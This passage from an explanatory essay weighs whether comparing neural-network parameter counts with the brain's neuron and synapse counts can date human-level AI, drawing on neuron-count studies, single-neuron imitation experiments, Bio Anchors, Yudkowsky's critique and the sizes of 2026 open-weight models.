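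| Epoch, 1952–2018 | 39.1 months | 7.6 years |

The target size matters most to forecasters who expect slow growth, but changing it shifts even their forecasts by far less than the 62 years between the earliest and latest fits to the textbook's networks.

### Counting neurons and synapses

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely worked out individual counts of about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion from the published summary. The 95% interval for an average is the sample average plus or minus t × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of brains. Here s is 8.1 billion and t is 3.18 for a sample of four, so the margin is 3.18 × 8.1 / 2, or about 13 billion. The true average for men could therefore be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

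Goriely found only one other study of whole brains, which used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67 billion neurons, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion, which ends where the men's interval begins. The men's brains were heavier, but among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defends the usual figure against criticism of the sample size and method. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* also gives that figure some support, because the four men's counts outside the cerebellum broadly agree with results from a different technique.

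This dispute hardly affects the forecast. Going from 61 to 99 billion is 0.7 doublings, or 1.7 years at the textbook's rate.

The choice of which neurons to include matters more. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which is best known for coordinating movement. Nowinski cites a count of 69 billion there. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 16 billion for the cortex and lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. These cortical counts would put the textbook's crossing date between 2049 and 2051.

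Comparisons with other animals give some reason to prefer the cortex as the measure of size. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, humans have 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons, while whales and elephants have 6 to 11 billion. But choosing the cortex because it ranks humans first is circular. Cortical counts also vary about twofold among people, so "human-sized" covers a wide range even for the cortex alone.

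Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, so AI Impacts starts its estimate from the neocortex. About 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each give 140 trillion synapses. The neocortex accounts for about 80% of the brain's volume but only 44% of its energy use, so AI Impacts guesses that the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses, or 180 to 320 trillion.

A direct count from a tiny piece of cortex fits the starting figure well. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes a fragment about half as big as a grain of rice, with about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. That is about 9,400 synapses per neuron. At the same ratio, 16 billion cortical neurons would have about 150 trillion synapses.

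The standard target of 100 trillion is probably too low, because the cortex alone seems to exceed it. If networks keep growing at the rate they have since GPT-3, raising the target to 180–320 trillion moves the forecast date from 2034 to between late 2035 and early 2037.

Much higher synapse totals have weaker support. AI Impacts traces one figure of 700 trillion to Wikipedia, which seems to have applied the neocortex's 7,000 synapses per neuron to all 100 billion neurons in the brain. Most of those are small cerebellar cells with only a few synapses each. Nowinski's range goes up to 30,000 synapses per neuron, but that number comes from 158 cortical neurons.

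Nowinski also halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, since every synapse joins two neurons. This is right only if the per-neuron figure includes outgoing connections as well as incoming ones. After halving, Nowinski's lowest and highest figures imply totals of 15 trillion and 2 quadrillion synapses, which would put the crossing date anywhere from 2030 to 2041.

### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

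Carlsmith (2020) explains in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that a single number, the synaptic weight, often represents the effect of a synapse. This weight is the expected change in the receiving cell's voltage when a spike, a brief electrical pulse, arrives from the sending cell. A parameter plays much the same role in an artificial network, so comparing parameters with synapses is not arbitrary.

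A synaptic weight captures only part of how neurons communicate. A synapse's strength changes over several timescales with the activity of the two cells it connects, whereas a trained network's parameters usually stay fixed while it runs. Neurons also exchange signals through gases, diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts. If the brain relies heavily on these processes to compute, one synapse could be equivalent to several parameters.

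But a parameter can also do the work of many synapses, because a network can reuse it. The small convolutional layer described in the first section applies each of its 375 weights at 9,216 positions in the picture. Without sharing, it would need about 3.5 million weights. A brain cannot reuse a synapse this way, so it needs separate connections for each part of the visual field.

There is no agreed number of parameters equivalent to one synapse, and the number may vary by task. If one synapse were equivalent to ten parameters, the crossing would move from 2034 to 2039, and if it were equivalent to a tenth of a parameter, the crossing would move to 2029.

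### Imitating a single neuron

Equating one nerve cell with one artificial neuron looks worse. In an experiment first published in 2021, Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how large a network must be to imitate one nerve cell. Beniaguev (2023) describes the experiment in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*.

They used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed it random input through its synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded its output. They then trained artificial networks to predict, from the same input, the cell's voltage and whether it would spike in each millisecond.

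As a check, the researchers first tested the method on a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and spikes when the total passes a threshold. A network with one hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. The pyramidal cell was far harder to imitate. The first network to succeed had seven layers of 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. It scored 0.991 on a standard measure of spike prediction, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

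To find the smallest adequate network, the researchers trained 137 networks of different sizes and set a pass mark of 0.991. Networks with five to eight layers passed. They needed this depth mainly because of NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse whose response depends on the voltage around them, so neighbouring synapses affect one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

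*In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre where the team worked, gives the result as 600 to 900 artificial neurons per cortical neuron. Applying this ratio to all 86 billion neurons in the brain moves the textbook's crossing date from 2056 to 2078–2080, while applying it only to the 16 billion in the cortex moves the date to 2072–2074. The cortex-only correction is easier to defend because the experiment gives no figure for the tiny cells of the cerebellum.

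Even that correction probably overstates how much computation intelligence needs. Beniaguev treats the network's size as an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller one. The network also had to reproduce a simulation of a rat neuron under random input, not a recording from a living brain. It had to match that simulation to the millisecond, a precision the brain may not need for most of what it does.

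The hidden layers are also less flexible than those of an ordinary network. Beniaguev notes that a real neuron learns mainly at its synapses, which correspond to the imitating network's input layer. The hidden layers represent the fixed behaviour of the cell. A brain made of such cells has a richer structure than one made of simple units, but it does not have 900 freely trainable neurons for every cortical cell.

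A more general problem is that the number of parts one system needs to imitate another depends on which is doing the imitating. A person needs a great many neurons to add two five-digit numbers, which a chip can do with a small circuit, but we would not conclude that the circuit is equivalent to that many neurons for every purpose. Likewise, an artificial network might need 900 units to copy a neuron's spikes but far fewer to do the neuron's useful work.

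Some forecasters avoid these exchange rates by using the brain's computation as the target. Carlsmith found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and thought 10¹⁵ would probably be enough. The range covers 13 doublings, so this target is even less certain than the number of synapses. Computers had reached this range by 2020, when a $10,000 chip could perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷.

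### From size to ability

A date for human-sized networks tells us when to expect human-level ability only if several other things are true:

1. The human brain's size is enough for human abilities.
2. An artificial neuron or parameter can do about as much useful work as its biological counterpart.
3. By the time developers can build a network of that size, they will have the data, computation and methods to train it to a human level.
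4. Much smaller networks cannot reach the same level.

Only the claim about the brain is beyond serious dispute. If the claims about equivalence and training also hold, networks can match people by the crossing date. They could still match people much earlier, unless smaller networks are incapable of it.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between a sufficient size and a necessary one. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, someone planning a second bridge knows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, the planner must also work out how many bricks would replace a given amount of steel. Anyone comparing networks with brains is in this second position.

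The brain could still be close to the minimum size needed for some tasks. Paul Christiano, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain uses methods that are nearly as efficient as possible and take up most of its resources. If so, a much smaller system could not match people at everything, although it might match them at most things.

The other main argument that size matters is that larger networks have generally performed better. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy relied on this pattern and drew on Carlsmith's work to estimate when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the world. It was more careful than a forecast based on size alone because it included the cost of training. *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the report's estimates as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052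 and nearly 80% by 2100.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with predicting the importance of scale and the AI boom, and judges that most critics of the report's assumptions were wrong. But Alexander no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, and puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Comparing computers with brains therefore did not give a good date.

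### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that such comparisons cannot give a date. He presents the case as an imaginary dialogue with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who forecast in 1988 that computers would match the brain's computing power around 2010 and that strong AI would follow at about the same time. Yudkowsky considers the hardware forecast nearly right, but human-level AI did not appear in 2010.

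In Yudkowsky's analysis, the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power follows a steady trend. Extrapolating that trend perfectly still wouldn't give a date, because the amount required is unknown and changes as researchers learn more.

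Yudkowsky also expects skilled builders could eventually match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to carry out an enormous number of operations at once. A chip can carry out billions of steps a second, one after another, and some problems take much less computation to solve that way.

We can add falling requirements to the crossing formula. Suppose that network size doubles every D years and that the size needed for human ability halves every H years. The gap then closes by 1/D + 1/H doublings a year, so

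time remaining = doublings still needed / (1/D + 1/H)

Kimi K3's total size is 5.2 doublings short of 100 trillion parameters. If the doubling time D is 1.54 years and the target stays fixed, the gap closes in eight years. If the size required for human ability also halved every two years, the gap would close in four and a half years, at the start of 2031. The 2031 date assumes that human ability would have required 100 trillion parameters in 2026, and nobody knows whether that is true.

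The model size needed to reach a given score has fallen on some tests. On MMLU, the size needed to score above 60% fell 142-fold in two years. The general trend is clearly downward, but this figure probably exaggerates it, since small models do better on exam questions than on many practical tasks.

Developers can also improve a model without changing its size, and a trend in parameter counts would not show that improvement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

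Brain comparisons can still reasonably be used to set a rough latest date. If a brain-sized network is enough and training methods only get better, human-level AI should arrive by the crossing date. But the methods must be good enough by then, and Moravec's forecast failed because they were not. Scale still matters under this objection, since Yudkowsky treats computing power as one of the three things that determine the date.

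### What models of known size can do

By late 2026, open-weight models of known size provided good evidence against the claim that much smaller networks cannot match skilled people. These models were not far behind the strongest closed ones. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September trailed the best closed one by three points on a broad index of test results. Closed models could handle software tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and open models reached the same level about four months later. Mozilla considers either kind good enough for tasks under eight hours.

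The largest of these open models, Kimi K3, has a parameter count that is less than 3% of the standard synapse target and 0.9% to 1.6% of the synapse counts in AI Impacts' range. Networks with far fewer parameters than a human brain has synapses can therefore do many tasks that take a skilled person most of a working day.

Neuron counts were an even worse guide to ability. On the textbook's scale of animals, GPT-3, with 4.7 million hidden neurons, falls between a bee and a frog, and A.X K2, with 31.6 million, falls just above a frog. Nobody could have predicted from these positions that such networks would write essays and computer programs.

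Size may still matter for two reasons. First, current models are much better at some tasks than at others, and METR's staff found them weak at work that requires judgment. Larger networks might be necessary for some of the missing abilities. Second, the brain's neurons also control a body and process its senses, so a fair comparison with a language model would leave out part of the brain. It is unclear how much to leave out, but leaving out 97% of its synapses would be hard to justify.

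The models also trained on far more text than any person could read. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years, so reading the model's training text would take well over a thousand such lifetimes. Kimi K2's abilities are evidence that a small network can do a great deal with enough data, but not that a network of that size could learn as much as a person from a person's experience.
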